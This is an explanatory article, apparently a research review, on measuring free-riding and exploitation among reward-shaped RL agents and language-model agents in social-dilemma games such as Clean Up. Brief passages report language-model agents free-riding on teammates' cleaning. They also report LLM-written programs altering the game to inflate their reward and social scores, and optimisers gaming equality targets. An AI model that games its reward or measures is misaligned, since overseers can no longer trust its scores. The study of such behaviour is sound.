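| DRIVE | −1 / −3 | 0 / −2 |
| No payments, rewards × 10 | −10 / 0 | −30 / −20 |
| MATE, token of 1, rewards × 10 | −8 / −1 | −29 / −20 |
| DRIVE, rewards × 10 | −10 / −30 | 0 / −20 |

A token of 1 is just large enough in the original game. After the rewards increase, it is too small, and MATE players do better by defecting. DRIVE's payments grow with the rewards, so cooperation remains the better choice. If rewards shrink, a fixed token can become too large, which risks idleness and bribery. Altmann and colleagues point out that the common practice of rescaling returns during training doesn't correct the ratio between the payments and the game's rewards.

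Tests of DRIVE used a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, Coins with two and four agents, and Harvest with 12, with 20 runs of each experiment. When rewards stayed the same, DRIVE and MATE achieved similar cooperation in the larger games. Other experiments changed the scale of the rewards during training. In one schedule, rewards grew steadily to five times their original size, and in another they decayed to about 2% of it. Neither change significantly affected DRIVE. MATE's cooperation deteriorated in every case except Harvest with steadily growing rewards. LIO did reasonably well in four-player Coins but much worse elsewhere.

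However, the exchange does not depend on what agents have done, so it could reward idleness in Clean Up. Suppose a harvester gains 1 point for an apple and reports it to a neighbour whose average reward is 0. The harvester's training reward falls to 0 and the neighbour receives 1, whether the neighbour has been cleaning the river or standing still. The experiments covered Coins and Harvest, where cooperation mainly requires restraint, but not Clean Up.

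All agents in the main experiments followed the protocol. Altmann and colleagues analysed non-reciprocating agents only theoretically. In the two-player game, a defector that sends no report avoids the penalty and keeps its reward of 0, while the cooperator gets −3. The researchers argue that silence gives no stable advantage, because the silent agent also forgoes helpful replies. But a reply helps only an agent that has just earned less than its neighbours' average, which is seldom true of a successful defector. The cooperator would still have a reason to stop cooperating, since defecting would raise its training reward from −3 to −2.

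In larger groups, a defector receives a penalty if it reports its reward and at least one neighbour answers truthfully. Altmann and colleagues concede that no payment scheme based on agents' own reports can punish an agent that always defects and never reports.

A defector could do more damage by reporting its reward and then ignoring the replies. The researchers analysed withheld and false messages, not this case, but the result follows from their formula. The defector trains on its game reward of 0, so it has no reason to change. The cooperator still subtracts the difference of −3, which raises its training reward from −3 to 0. That is above the −2 it would get by defecting, so it learns to keep cooperating while losing 3 points a round in the game. If DRIVE's payments were binding transfers of points, the defector could not avoid its penalty this way.

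## How can a tester check that the environment poses a dilemma?

A selfish newcomer can exploit cooperators only in a game where defecting among them earns more reward than cooperating. Otherwise, a selfish agent that has learned the game well will cooperate too, and finding no free-riding won't show how the shaped agents would fare when defecting is more rewarding. The tester therefore has to check the game first, which took one line of arithmetic for the five-player public goods game but takes an experiment for Clean Up or Commons Harvest.

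### The formal conditions

A tester can reduce the game to one choice per player, between cooperating and defecting. The tester picks one set of policies that count as cooperating and another that count as defecting, runs many episodes with different mixtures of the two, and records what each kind earns. *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (2017) defined sequential social dilemmas this way for two players, and Hughes and colleagues extended the definition to larger groups.

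They write R_c(ℓ) and R_d(ℓ) for the average returns of cooperators and defectors when ℓ players cooperate. A game with N players is a sequential social dilemma if it meets three conditions:

1. Mutual cooperation beats mutual defection: R_c(N) > R_d(0).
2. Mutual cooperation beats cooperating while everyone else defects: R_c(N) > R_c(0).
3. Fear, greed or both give agents a reason to defect. Fear means that R_d(i) > R_c(i) when i is small enough, so an agent defects to avoid exploitation. Greed means that R_d(i) > R_c(i) when i is large enough, so an agent defects to exploit others.

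The third condition is easy to misapply because its returns depend on the number of cooperators among a player's co-players, not in the whole group. A group without cooperators has no cooperators' return to average, so R_c(0) can only mean the return of a lone cooperator. Fear and greed have to use the same count. Suppose the experimenter in the five-player game multiplied the pot by six instead of three. Each contributor would get back 1.2 units for every unit it gave, so a player would always earn more by contributing, and there would be no dilemma. But free-riders would still earn 1 unit more than contributors in every mixed group, so a tester who compared the two within a group would wrongly find both fear and greed.

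A tester can make the right comparison with a Schelling diagram, named after the economist Thomas Schelling. It plots a single agent's return from cooperating, R_c(ℓ + 1), and from defecting, R_d(ℓ), when ℓ of its co-players cooperate. *OpenSocialJax* (Guo, Fang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark in which language models play social dilemmas with hidden rules, calls these returns C(x) and D(x), where x is the number of cooperating co-players.

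### Reading a Schelling diagram

The table gives invented numbers for a five-player game similar to Clean Up. Each row shows what one agent would earn by joining four others.

| Cooperators among the other four (x) | Earns by cooperating, C(x) | Earns by defecting, D(x) | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 10 | Defect |
| 1 | 40 | 30 | Cooperate |
| 2 | 60 | 55 | Cooperate |
| 3 | 65 | 80 | Defect |
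| 4 | 70 | 95 | Defect |

If everyone cooperates, each agent earns C(4) = 70. This is more than the 10 each earns if all defect and more than the 5 a lone cooperator earns, so the game meets the first two conditions. The top row shows fear, because an agent among four defectors loses 5 by cooperating. The last two rows show greed.

The table also shows where selfish agents would settle. If all five start by cooperating, one gains 25 by defecting, and a second then gains 15. The other three keep cooperating, since defecting would drop each from 60 to 55. Universal defection is also stable. Du and colleagues describe a measure of how hard that state is to escape, the minimum viable coalition size. It is the smallest number of cooperators who each earn more than a defector does when everyone defects. Here it is two, because two cooperators earn 40 each.

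For example, *Statistical discrimination in learning agents* (2021) describes a six-player game in which each player either paddles or flails. An agent that joined three paddlers and two flailers earned about 800 by paddling and about 490 by flailing, so it had an incentive to paddle.

Greed matters more than fear in a test of exploitation. In the invented game, an agent that defects when the other four are cooperating gains 25, while each of their payoffs falls from 70 to 65. If those four keep cooperating, the defector is exploiting them. If D(3) and D(4) were only 50 and 60, the game would still be a dilemma because of fear, but a selfish agent that joined four cooperators would do best by cooperating.

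*Learning to Balance Altruism and Self-interest Based on Empathy in Mixed-Motive Games* (2024) classifies two-player dilemmas by fear and greed. The Stag Hunt has only fear, Snowdrift (also called Chicken) has only greed, and the Prisoner's Dilemma has both.

Willis and colleagues use a stricter definition, which requires the group's total reward to rise whenever an agent switches from defecting to cooperating, whatever the others do. The invented game fails this requirement because the group doesn't need a fifth cleaner. With four cooperators and one defector, the total is 4 × 65 + 95 = 355, but with five cooperators it is 350.

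### Where the two sets of policies come from

Nobody can write down the ideal cooperating or defecting policy for Clean Up, so researchers have to produce examples of each.

| Study and game | Cooperators | Defectors |
|---|---|---|
| Hughes and colleagues, Clean Up | Able to clean, with a small group reward | Unable to clean |
| Hughes and colleagues, Harvest | Unable to pick apples where few remain | Free to pick any apple |
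| Willis and colleagues, Clean Up and Commons Harvest | Agents from training with reward exchange | Agents from training on their own reward |
| Guo and colleagues, all nine *SocialJax* games | Agents from training on a team reward | Agents from training on their own reward |
| Guo, Fang and colleagues, versions of both games | A language model with instructions to put the group first | The same model with instructions to consider only its own score |

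Agents with the cleaning action disabled clearly free-ride, but they cannot clean even when cleaning would raise their own reward. Because the river starts out polluted, a group of them always scores zero, so the first condition is almost guaranteed to hold. The rule for cooperators in Harvest may also exaggerate how much reward agents give up by cooperating. It forbids them from picking the remaining apples near the end of an episode, when regrowth no longer matters and a sensible cooperator would pick them.

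When agents learn their own ways of cooperating and defecting, the two behaviours can end up similar. In Willis and colleagues' Clean Up groups, both cooperators and defectors tended to clean the river, but the cooperators started at a lower pollution level. The study's diagram therefore measures the temptation to clean later, which is weaker evidence about an agent that never cleans. Averaging over 225 episodes reduced the effect of luck during play, but each set of policies came from a single training run, so luck in training could still affect the result. The defectors had also trained only with other selfish agents. They had little chance to learn how to exploit reliable cooperators, so D(x) may be too low when x is large.

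A tester can instruct agents to cooperate or defect, which takes less work than training them to. Guo, Fang and colleagues gave every agent the same model, GPT-6-Luna, and nearly the same prompt, changing only a few sentences about its role. Defectors were free to clean if they thought it would help them, while cooperators were told they were willing to give up some of their own apples for the group. A model that follows this instruction closely may sacrifice more than cooperation requires, which would lower C(x) and exaggerate the temptation to defect. The agents also took notes and watched one another, so the same instruction could lead to different behaviour in different groups. Each mixture played only three episodes of five 400-step trials, and the averages include first trials, when agents were still working out the rules.

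In the language models' version of Clean Up, the diagram showed greed but no fear. Apples grew only if somebody cleaned, so a lone cooperator earned more than an agent in a group where everyone defected. In their version of Commons Harvest, defecting earned more than cooperating at every value of x.

Studies of Commons Harvest disagree about whether an agent can exploit cooperators by defecting. Willis and colleagues found that an agent always gained by defecting, even if all its co-players cooperated. Guo and colleagues found fear in all three of their versions, but an agent among cooperators did better by cooperating. The two studies used different implementations and policies. For example, Guo and colleagues' cooperators became more reluctant to harvest when a defector was present. Choosing Commons Harvest therefore doesn't guarantee that a selfish newcomer has anything to gain, so the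 tester has to redraw the diagram with the policies that will appear in the test.

Even a careful diagram leaves out much of the game. As the 2017 paper points out, cooperation is usually a matter of degree, so researchers have to set thresholds. They might count an agent as a cooperator if it cleans at least 40% of the time and as a defector if it cleans less than 5% of the time. An agent that cleans 20% of the time would belong to neither group, yet it might earn more than agents in either.

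Du and colleagues also note that the formal definitions assume symmetrical games, in which every player faces the same choices and rewards. If some agents earn more per apple than others, an average over all agents can hide a group with no incentive to defect. Suppose high-reward agents gain 30 points by defecting and low-reward agents lose 10. With equal numbers of each, the average gain is 10, although half the agents would do better to cooperate. Demir and colleagues therefore drew separate curves for each type of agent in their unequal versions of Coins and Harvest. Both types earned more by defecting, so the inequality had not removed the dilemma for either.

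### A game that turned out not to be a dilemma

Willis and colleagues found that Externality Mushrooms, a five-player game, did not meet their definition of a dilemma, even though it appears to tempt agents to be selfish. The reward for eating a green mushroom is shared, while the reward for eating a red one is not. Blue mushrooms are worth 3 points, divided among everyone except the eater. Orange mushrooms destroy red ones, so agents can use them as punishment.

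The cooperators were the selfish agents that had learned to eat green mushrooms by starting alone, and the defectors were the selfish agents that mostly ate red ones. The group's total reward was highest when exactly one agent defected, which breaks the rule that cooperation must always raise the total. Agents also generally earned more for themselves by cooperating.

In Externality Mushrooms, an agent that eats a green mushroom instead of a red one gets 0.6 fewer points immediately. But this makes extra green mushrooms grow, and two of them give the agent 0.8 points once anyone eats them, ignoring any red mushrooms that might have grown instead. Hughes and colleagues call a social dilemma intertemporal if defecting is the best choice in the short term. Defecting is also best in the short term in Externality Mushrooms, but the game lacks the lasting conflict of interest that would make it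 a dilemma.

Without this check, a tester might conclude that shaping overcame a temptation to free-ride when it had only helped the agents discover what was already in their own interest.

The game could still contain a dilemma despite this finding, because the diagram compares selfish agents that learned well with selfish agents that learned badly. It doesn't isolate the choice to eat blue mushrooms, which give the eater no immediate reward. Willis and colleagues suggest agents may be eating too few of them. If that were the main problem, sharing rewards should have raised the total reward, but the total fell slightly. The researchers think sharing probably made the best selfish strategy harder to learn.

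The *SocialJax* version of the game has different regrowth rules, and agents freeze while digesting, for 10 steps after a red mushroom and 20 after a blue one. Guo and colleagues report that this version shows fear. The group's reward rose from 232 with individual reward to 415 when a co-player's reward counted half as much as an agent's own. The new rules may have created a dilemma, but if the selfish agents also failed to learn the long-term value of green mushrooms, that could again explain their low score.

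### Choosing a suite of games

A seven-player diagram requires eight mixtures of policies, and the training beforehand takes much more compute. Willis and colleagues' search for the self-interest level took 810 million steps per game, not counting the earlier training. The choice of suite can therefore determine whether a tester has enough compute to repeat the check.

| Suite | Social dilemma games | Players | Computing |
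|---|---|---|---|
| Melting Pot | A wide range, including Clean Up, Commons Harvest and Externality Mushrooms | 7 in the first two, 5 in the third | Runs on ordinary processors (CPUs) |
| *SocialJax* | Nine, including Clean Up and three versions of Commons Harvest | 2 to 7 | Runs thousands of copies on a graphics processor (GPU) |
| JaxMARL | Coins and STORM | 2 in Coins | Runs on a GPU |
| *OpenSocialJax* | Versions of Clean Up and Commons Harvest with changing maps and hidden rules | 5 | Queries a language model for each agent at every step |

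Guo and colleagues also mention an older open-source repository with only Clean Up and Harvest, and two general game libraries, OpenSpiel and PettingZoo, that include a few classic dilemmas. All of these run on CPUs. Melting Pot supplies unfamiliar co-players for tests, but the code for the learning algorithms behind its published results is not public.

*SocialJax* reports training at least 50 times faster than Melting Pot's baselines in RLlib, a general reinforcement learning library. The gain comes from running many games in parallel. A single copy of Clean Up is slower in *SocialJax*, at about 1,100 steps per second compared with 2,700 in the original, but 4,096 copies on one GPU run about 610,000 steps per second in total. For Coins, Guo and colleagues report a billion training steps in under 3 hours, compared with about 150 hours in RLlib.

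The RLlib time is an estimate based on its measured speed, not a full run of a billion steps. The paper's appendix gives a wider range of speed-ups, from about 30 to 800 times, across the two open-source libraries used with Melting Pot. Some of the gain may come from simpler input, because *SocialJax* agents see a grid of symbols while Melting Pot produces images. Willis and colleagues reduced the computation that images require in Melting Pot by shrinking each grid square to a single pixel.

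For language models, the main constraint is the number of queries. An episode in which five agents play five trials of 400 steps takes up to 10,000 queries, so a diagram with six mixtures and three episodes per mixture takes up to 180,000.

Testers can also save computing time by using fewer players, but this may remove the dilemma. In Willis and colleagues' experiments, selfish agents ruined Commons Harvest only in groups of five or more. A tester who changes the group size therefore needs a new Schelling diagram.

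## Which measurements and controls show that shaping caused free-riding?

Even when a game is known to tempt agents to defect, a tester still has to find out whether any of them did and whether shaping was the reason. The group's total reward, or collective return, helps little with either question, because an apple adds 1 to the total whoever picks it and cleaning adds nothing.

Mohamed and colleagues give a clear example from five-player Clean Up. They trained benevolent agents to favour actions that raise the other agents' average reward, which the benevolent agents either observed or estimated.

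| Group | Apples, whole group | Apples, poorest agent | Cleaning done by the two poorest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selfish | 248 | 5 | – |
| Benevolent, true rewards | 1,530 | 0 | 96% |
| Benevolent, estimated rewards | 1,286 | 83 | 89% |
| Inequity-averse, estimated rewards | 1,353 | 252 | 51% |

If everyone cleaned equally, the two poorest agents would do 40% of the cleaning. The benevolent group with true rewards collected the most apples, but its richest agent ate a third of them and did almost no cleaning, while one of the two agents that kept the river clean ate nothing. The inequity-averse group collected 12% fewer apples but divided the work and the harvest far more evenly.

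The shaped groups contained no selfish agents, so these figures concern free-riding, not exploitation by outsiders.

### Measuring work and reward

The most direct evidence of free-riding is each agent's contribution. In Clean Up, a tester can count either cleaning actions or the waste that each agent removes. *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation* (Wei, Ogura and colleagues, 2022) counts actions, so an agent gets credit for firing its cleaning beam at clean water. *OpenSocialJax* (Guo, Fang and colleagues) counts cleared waste tiles, which can miss useful work. In its version of Clean Up, agents must lighten dark waste in two steps before anyone can clear it, and each step needs a different tool. In one trial with GPT-6-Sol, an agent saw one teammate lighten 11 tiles and another clear 12, while it cleared none itself and ate 15 apples. A count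 of cleared tiles alone would class both this agent and the teammate that lightened tiles as free-riders.

Restraint in Commons Harvest involves no action that a tester could count, so researchers measure sustainability, the average time step at which agents collect their rewards:

S = (1/N) × Σ (average step at which agent i collects reward)

If a group harvests at a steady rate through a 1,000-step episode, S is about 500. In Mohamed and colleagues' experiments, selfish agents scored 46 because they stripped the map almost immediately, while benevolent agents with estimated rewards scored 195.

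Agents can score high on sustainability even when their harvest is small. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (Gallego, 2026) studies policies that language models write as computer programs, and it also tests a simple learning agent in Gathering, another apple-picking game. That agent scored 508 for sustainability but collected only a sixth as many apples as the best policy. Sustainability is also averaged over the group, so it can hide one greedy agent among several patient ones.

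The Gini coefficient measures how unequally the agents' returns are divided:

G = Σᵢ Σⱼ |Rᵢ − Rⱼ| / (2N × Σᵢ Rᵢ)

Here Rᵢ is agent i's return and N is the number of agents. G is 0 when all returns are equal and 1 − 1/N when one agent has everything, which is 0.8 in a group of five. Many papers report equality, which is 1 − G. Wei and colleagues replace 2N with 2(N − 1), so that equality is 0 when one agent has everything. In a two-player game where one agent has everything, equality is 0.5 with the usual formula and 0 with theirs.

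Equality can also fall below zero if some agents finish with negative returns. For example, returns of 10 and −5 give an equality of −0.5. Gallego's version of Clean Up deducts a point for each use of the cleaning beam, so a dedicated cleaner can easily finish with a negative return. He interprets an equality of −1.75 in one set of runs as a sign of free-riding. That is plausible, but agents can also fine one another 50 points, and those fines could produce the same score.

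Equal returns don't prove that everyone contributed. In *OpenSocialJax*, teams of GPT-6-Sol agents divided their apples about as evenly as teams of Claude Opus 5.5 agents, but the GPT-6-Sol teams collected far fewer and cleaned less as the trials went on. Wei and colleagues therefore apply their equality formula to cleaning as well as reward. A pair's labour equality is 0 if one agent does all the cleaning and 1 if both clean equally.

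Guo, Fang and colleagues summarise the division of work with the effective number of cleaners:

effective number = 1 / Σ sᵢ²

where sᵢ is agent i's share of the cleaning. Suppose five agents have shares of 0.4, 0.4, 0.2, 0 and 0. The squares add up to 0.16 + 0.16 + 0.04 = 0.36, and 1/0.36 is about 2.8. Three agents cleaned, but the result is slightly below 3 because one did only half as much as each of the others. Five equal shares would give 5, and a single cleaner would give 1. In Mohamed and colleagues' benevolent group with true rewards, where two agents did 96% of the cleaning, the effective number could be at most about 2.2.

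The formula uses shares, so it doesn't measure the total amount of work. A team that clears 10 tiles and a team that clears 1,000 can both have 2.8 effective cleaners.

### Free-riding or a division of labour?

Having few cleaners isn't necessarily a problem. Agents that stay at the river save the walk to the orchard and back, so two specialists may clean as much as five agents taking turns. A tester can distinguish specialisation from free-riding by checking whether total cleaning stays steady, whether agents swap roles, and whether the cleaners get enough in return.

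Guo, Fang and colleagues tested eight language models on three configurations of the game, each with its own map and tool rules. Each team consisted of five copies of the same model and played five trials per configuration. The effective number of cleaners tended to fall over the trials for every model except Qwen3.5-4B. The researchers then compared total cleaning in trials 2 and 5, leaving out trial 1 because agents were still learning to use the tools.

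| Models | Total cleaning | Returns | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5, Gemma 4 31B | Held up, with a slight fall for Claude | Held up or rose | Division of labour |
| GPT-6-Sol, GPT-6-Luna, Qwen3.8-27B, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | Fell noticeably | Fell | Free-riding |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | Fell slightly | Fell | Unclear |
| Qwen3.5-4B | Rose | – | Late learning of the tools |

The agents' notes support the free-riding explanation. After a successful trial, one agent wrote, "I can rely on other agents' cleanup while focusing on harvesting." Guo, Fang and colleagues suggest that agents credited their good scores to harvesting because they saw only their own rewards and couldn't tell how much the team's cleaning had helped. But notes can't replace measurements of behaviour, because agents don't always do what they plan. One GLM-5.3-Flash agent planned to clear a belt of waste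 early in the next trial and then cleared none.

These agents were not reward-shaped. Their prompts specified that only the apples they ate themselves would count, and they adapted through their notes, not through training on a changed reward. The experiment therefore shows how to detect free-riding and that it can develop without shaping, but not that shaping causes it. With only three configurations per model, the classification of individual models is tentative.

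Guo, Fang and colleagues did not measure whether agents swapped roles, which a Gini coefficient from a single episode can't show. Suppose two agents take turns cleaning, and in each episode the cleaner earns nothing while the other agent earns 100. Each episode looks as unequal as possible, yet after two episodes both agents have 100. Mohamed and colleagues therefore compared agents in Clean Up by their average returns over the last 20,000 training steps, equivalent to 20 episodes.

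They examined role-swapping most closely in five-player Escape Room, where three agents must pull a lever so that the other two can leave. Each agent that pulls loses 1 point and each that leaves gains 10, so the best total is 17 whether or not the agents swap roles. The researchers recorded how often each agent left. The standard deviation of these rates is about 0.5 if the same two agents always leave and 0 if all five leave equally often. It was 0.49 for benevolent agents with true rewards. For inequity-averse agents that kept a record across episodes, it was 0.13, and the poorest agent's average return was 1.27 instead of −1.

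Sharing the role reduced the total to about 13, mainly because the agents failed to coordinate. Each agent pulled the lever on the first step about 35% of the time, apparently without regard to the others. Independent choices at that rate produce exactly three pullers only 18% of the time, which is what the researchers observed. A drop in the total after agents begin sharing roles is therefore not evidence that one of them has started to shirk.

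A tester can judge whether cleaners get enough in return by comparing their extrinsic reward with what agents earn without shaping. In Clean Up, Mohamed and colleagues' selfish agents averaged about 50 apples each. The poorest agent in the benevolent group with true rewards had none, while the poorest in the benevolent group with estimated rewards had 83. Three agents in the estimated-rewards group contributed little and so were free-riding, but even the agents that did most of the cleaning were better off than the average selfish agent.

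In the *OpenSocialJax* notes, a GPT-6-Luna agent reported clearing 49 tiles and spending 114 steps in or beside the river without eating an apple. In the same trial, a teammate ate 39 apples without entering the river. By contrast, a Claude Opus 5.5 agent that had been clearing waste collected 20 apples by moving to the orchard late in the trial.

### Counting free-riders in two-player Clean Up

Wei and colleagues tested whether a different kind of shaping could reduce free-riding. Their method, Altruistic and Fairness Preference, combines an agent's own future return with the other agent's:

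u = (α × own^ρ + (1 − α) × other^ρ)^(1/ρ)

The weight α determines how much an agent's own return counts in the formula. When ρ is 1, the formula is an ordinary weighted sum, and lower values of ρ penalise inequality. In Clean Up, the researchers used α = 0.3 and ρ = 0.2.

Suppose there are 100 apples to divide. With α = 0.3 and a plain weighted sum, an agent values an equal split at 50 but giving its partner everything at 70, so it would accept cleaning while harvesting nothing. With ρ = 0.2, the equal split is still worth 50, but giving everything away is worth only about 17 and keeping everything is worth less than 1. Both agents then have a reason to aim for an outcome in which both harvest.

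The researchers trained pairs of agents for 50,000 episodes in each of ten runs. They classed an agent as a free-rider if it averaged fewer than 50 cleaning actions per 1,000-step episode, and as a cleaner otherwise. The table gives results for a harder version of the game in which the cleaning beam fails half the time. Reward and cleaning are the pair's totals per episode.

| Training reward | Runs with two cleaners | Runs with one cleaner | Runs with none | Reward | Cleaning actions | Labour equality |
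|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altruism and fairness | 9 | 1 | 0 | 310 | 300 | 0.74 |
| Team reward | 0 | 10 | 0 | 180 | 280 | 0 |
| Selfish | 0 | 10 | 0 | 120 | 180 | 0 |
| Inequity aversion | 2 | 7 | 1 | 140 | 170 | 0.22 |

One agent did all the cleaning in every run, both under the team reward and in the selfish pairs. The team reward therefore failed to remove this pattern, though it did make the cleaner work harder. A tester who looked only at the team-reward row might wrongly conclude that the reward had created the lazy agent.

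The team-reward pairs also cleaned almost as much as the altruistic and fair pairs but earned 42% less. Their division of labour was inefficient, and Wei and colleagues don't isolate the reason.

In the standard version of the game, only six of the ten altruistic and fair pairs contained two cleaners. Part of this difference may come from the threshold. Every shot works in the standard version, so an agent needs about half as many shots to remove the same waste. An agent that used 80 shots in the harder version might need only 40 and count as a free-rider. The threshold can also hide unequal work, since two agents that cleaned 60 and 240 times would both count as cleaners with a labour equality of only 0.4. The count of cleaners is easy to read, but a tester should also report the underlying numbers.

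### Controls for the effect of shaping

Detecting a free-rider in a shaped group doesn't show that shaping produced it. The following controls each rule out a different explanation.

| Control | Explanation it rules out |
|---|---|
| Selfish agents with the same game and learning algorithm | The free-riding would have happened without shaping |
| Several strengths of shaping | The result depends on one unusual setting |
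| An agent's own reward rescaled, with no information about others | Any change in the size or timing of rewards would have the same effect |
| A separate network for each agent | Agents contribute alike only because they share a policy |
| Many training runs with different random seeds | Chance during training decided who worked |
| Returns and contributions for each agent | Group averages hide a few idle agents |

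The selfish baseline was decisive in Wei and colleagues' experiment, but it is harder to interpret when selfish agents barely clean, because nobody can free-ride on a river that stays polluted. In Mohamed and colleagues' Clean Up groups, benevolent shaping increased the harvest sixfold and left the cleaning to a few agents. Shaping created both the shared benefit and the opportunity to free-ride on it, so counting only the free-riders would make it look worse than it was.

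Wei and colleagues also varied the strength of each preference. As they lowered α from 0.9, agents became more altruistic, cleaned more and shared the cleaning more evenly. But when α became very small, equality of both reward and labour fell sharply. A test at a single strength could therefore have found that altruism either reduces or increases free-riding. Lowering ρ, the fairness parameter, made reward and labour more equal without significantly changing the total amount of cleaning. This suggests that altruism mainly affects how much work the pair does, while fairness affects how they divide it.

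How researchers choose a setting can also influence the result. Mohamed and colleagues tried 108 settings in five-player Clean Up. Up to about 1,000 apples, groups that collected more generally also shared more evenly. Above that, the settings split into two branches. Sharing kept improving in one, while in the other the total rose but some agents ended up with little. Choosing the setting with the highest total favoured the unequal branch, so they also chose a setting by Nash welfare, a geometric mean of the agents' returns that falls sharply when any agent earns almost nothing.

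The rescaling control is less common. Shaping based on a running record of rewards can change how an agent learns even if the record contains only its own apples. Mohamed and colleagues tested agents with this kind of record in Commons Harvest. As a group, these agents collected 302 apples, compared with 211 for ordinary selfish agents, and ate them later on average, at step 108 instead of step 46. They also had higher Nash welfare than any of the shaped groups.

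Concern for others can't explain those gains, because these agents had no information about others. The benevolent agents with estimated rewards collected 416 apples, so shaping may still have helped, but comparing them only with ordinary selfish agents would overstate its effect. The reported results for this control come from Commons Harvest, so they don't show how much of the improvement in Clean Up has the same cause.

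Mohamed and colleagues gave every agent its own network, which allowed one to become a cleaner while another stayed in the orchard. Agents that share a policy can also split into these roles. In one of Gallego's experiments, all ten agents ran the same program, but it allowed only four of them, identified by number, to clean, which made the other six permanent free-riders.

The number of training runs matters because small early differences can decide which agent becomes the cleaner, or whether anyone does. If free-riding developed in half of all runs, a study with three runs would have a 1 in 8 chance of missing it, and a study with eight runs would have a 1 in 256 chance. Mohamed and colleagues chose their settings using three seeds and then trained new agents on eight others, so a setting that did well by luck in the first three would not keep its advantage.

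If a tester ranks the agents in each run by return and then averages the returns at each rank over several runs, the top rank will have a higher average than the bottom one even if the differences are pure chance. The tester should compare this gap with the gap in selfish groups ranked the same way, and check that the same agents stay at the bottom over many episodes.

### Feeding the measures back to the optimiser

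A designer who finds free-riding with these measures may want to use them to improve the agents. Gallego tested this use with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Each model wrote a program to control all ten players in Clean Up, then revised it three times using feedback. In one version of the test, the feedback contained the previous program and its average reward per agent. In the other, it also included scores for efficiency (the group's reward per step), equality, sustainability and peace (how many agents remained in play rather than knocked out by beams).

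Both versions told the model to maximise the average reward per agent. The social scores were there as information, not as targets.

| Model | Feedback | Group reward per step | Equality | Sustainability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Reward only | 1.79 | 0.13 | 386 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Reward and social scores | 2.75 | 0.54 | 433 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Reward only | 1.14 | −0.47 | 233 |
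| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Reward and social scores | 1.37 | 0.09 | 295 |

Gallego explains that a low reward can have opposite causes, so the reward alone doesn't show which way the model should change the program. Too few cleaners leave the river polluted, while too many waste effort that could go into harvesting. Low sustainability points to too little cleaning, and low equality points to too much, since the cleaners do the work while others collect the apples.

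The programs fit this account. The one that let only four fixed agents clean came from reward-only feedback. With the social scores, a model wrote a program that assigned more cleaners as pollution rose. But that program also moved cleaners to where each shot would remove more waste, and it isn't obvious how an equality score would suggest that. Each version had only three independent runs, and their results overlapped. Gallego also didn't test whether equally detailed information with no social content, such as the pollution level, would have helped as much.

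Using a social measure as a target is riskier. When Mohamed and colleagues selected settings for Nash welfare in Commons Harvest, several of their shaped groups became more equal only because they harvested as little as selfish agents. An optimiser can meet an equality target by making everyone equally poor. Gallego also found that programs able to alter the game could inflate both their reward and their social scores.

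A designer who gives the optimiser equality scores should judge the final agents on measures the optimiser wasn't given, such as each agent's share of the cleaning. In Gallego's best Clean Up result, equality rose to 0.54, but this could have happened because more agents were cleaning or because the same few cleaners were keeping more of the apples.

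## How should shaped agents be tested against selfish and adaptive co-players?

Most of the overworked cleaners and idle harvesters described so far came from groups whose members had all trained the same way. Finding out whether outsiders can exploit shaped agents requires a mixed-population test, which puts shaped agents in the same game as agents trained differently and compares what each type earns.

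### Playing every mixture

The tester first trains shaped and selfish groups in separate runs. If they learned together, a poor result could mean either that the selfish agents exploited the shaped ones or that the shaped ones never learned to cooperate. The same ambiguity affects Hughes and colleagues' guilty agents.

The selfish agents also have to be competent. In the *SocialJax* tests, selfish Clean Up groups collected no apples, so agents from such groups may never have learned to pick one. They could look harmless among reliable cleaners only because they play badly. The head start that Willis and colleagues gave their Clean Up agents avoids this problem.

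After training, the tester stops all learning and runs the game with every mixture of the two types. A five-player game has six mixtures, from no shaped agents to five. This method, called empirical game-theoretic analysis, reduces a complex game to a choice between fixed policies.

Within each mixture, the tester rotates the agents so that each type plays equally often in every seat. This matters most when the shaped agents have divided up the work. If two of them clean and three harvest, putting a selfish agent in a cleaner's seat removes half the cleaning, while putting it in a harvester's seat may change nothing. With two types of agent and five seats, the six mixtures include 32 seatings in total.

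The tester records each type's extrinsic return and how much it cleaned or held back. The table shows invented results for a five-player game.

| Shaped agents | Selfish agents | Each shaped agent earns | Each selfish agent earns | Whole group earns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 | 100 | – | 500 |
| 4 | 1 | 80 | 130 | 450 |
| 3 | 2 | 55 | 95 | 355 |
| 2 | 3 | 30 | 65 | 255 |
| 1 | 4 | 5 | 35 | 145 |
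| 0 | 5 | – | 20 | 100 |

Three measures come from these numbers:

- **The invader's gain** is 130 − 100 = 30. A selfish agent that joins four shaped ones earns 30 more than a shaped agent would in its place.
- **The cooperators' loss** is 100 − 80 = 20 for each of the four shaped agents.
- **The lone cooperator's shortfall** is 20 − 5 = 15. A shaped agent among four selfish ones earns 15 less than it would if all five were selfish.

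The invader's gain should be measured against what it would have earned by cooperating with the same four shaped agents. Comparing it with its co-players' 80 overstates the gain, because part of that gap of 50 is their loss. Comparing it with the 20 that selfish agents earn among themselves is also misleading, because any agent earns more among cooperators. If the selfish agent had earned only 90 among the four shaped agents, it would still have earned 70 more than among selfish ones, but less than it would have earned by cooperating.

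The other rows show that selfishness would spread if each developer chose the type that earns more. If one member of the group is already selfish, a second agent earns 95 by being selfish and 80 by being shaped. Being selfish also earns more in every remaining row, so all the agents would end up selfish and earn 20 each.

The tester also has to check that the agents that lost out kept cooperating. If the four shaped agents halved their cleaning when the selfish agent arrived, that reduction may have caused much of the loss.

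A newcomer can also lower the other agents' returns without being selfish. Agents that trained together may have coordinated habits, such as a regular order for visiting the river, that any stranger could disrupt. The tester should therefore also replace one shaped agent with a shaped agent from another training run. If the remaining four then earn 90 each, half of their loss of 20 comes from having a stranger in the group.

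Repeating the test with several pairs of training runs matters more than playing extra episodes with one pair. An average gain of 30 over five pairs could mean that the invader gained about 30 each time, or that it gained 150 once and nothing in the other four. The tester should report the gain for each pair, because shaping that occasionally fails badly needs a different remedy from shaping that always allows a little exploitation.

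### A mixed arena of language models

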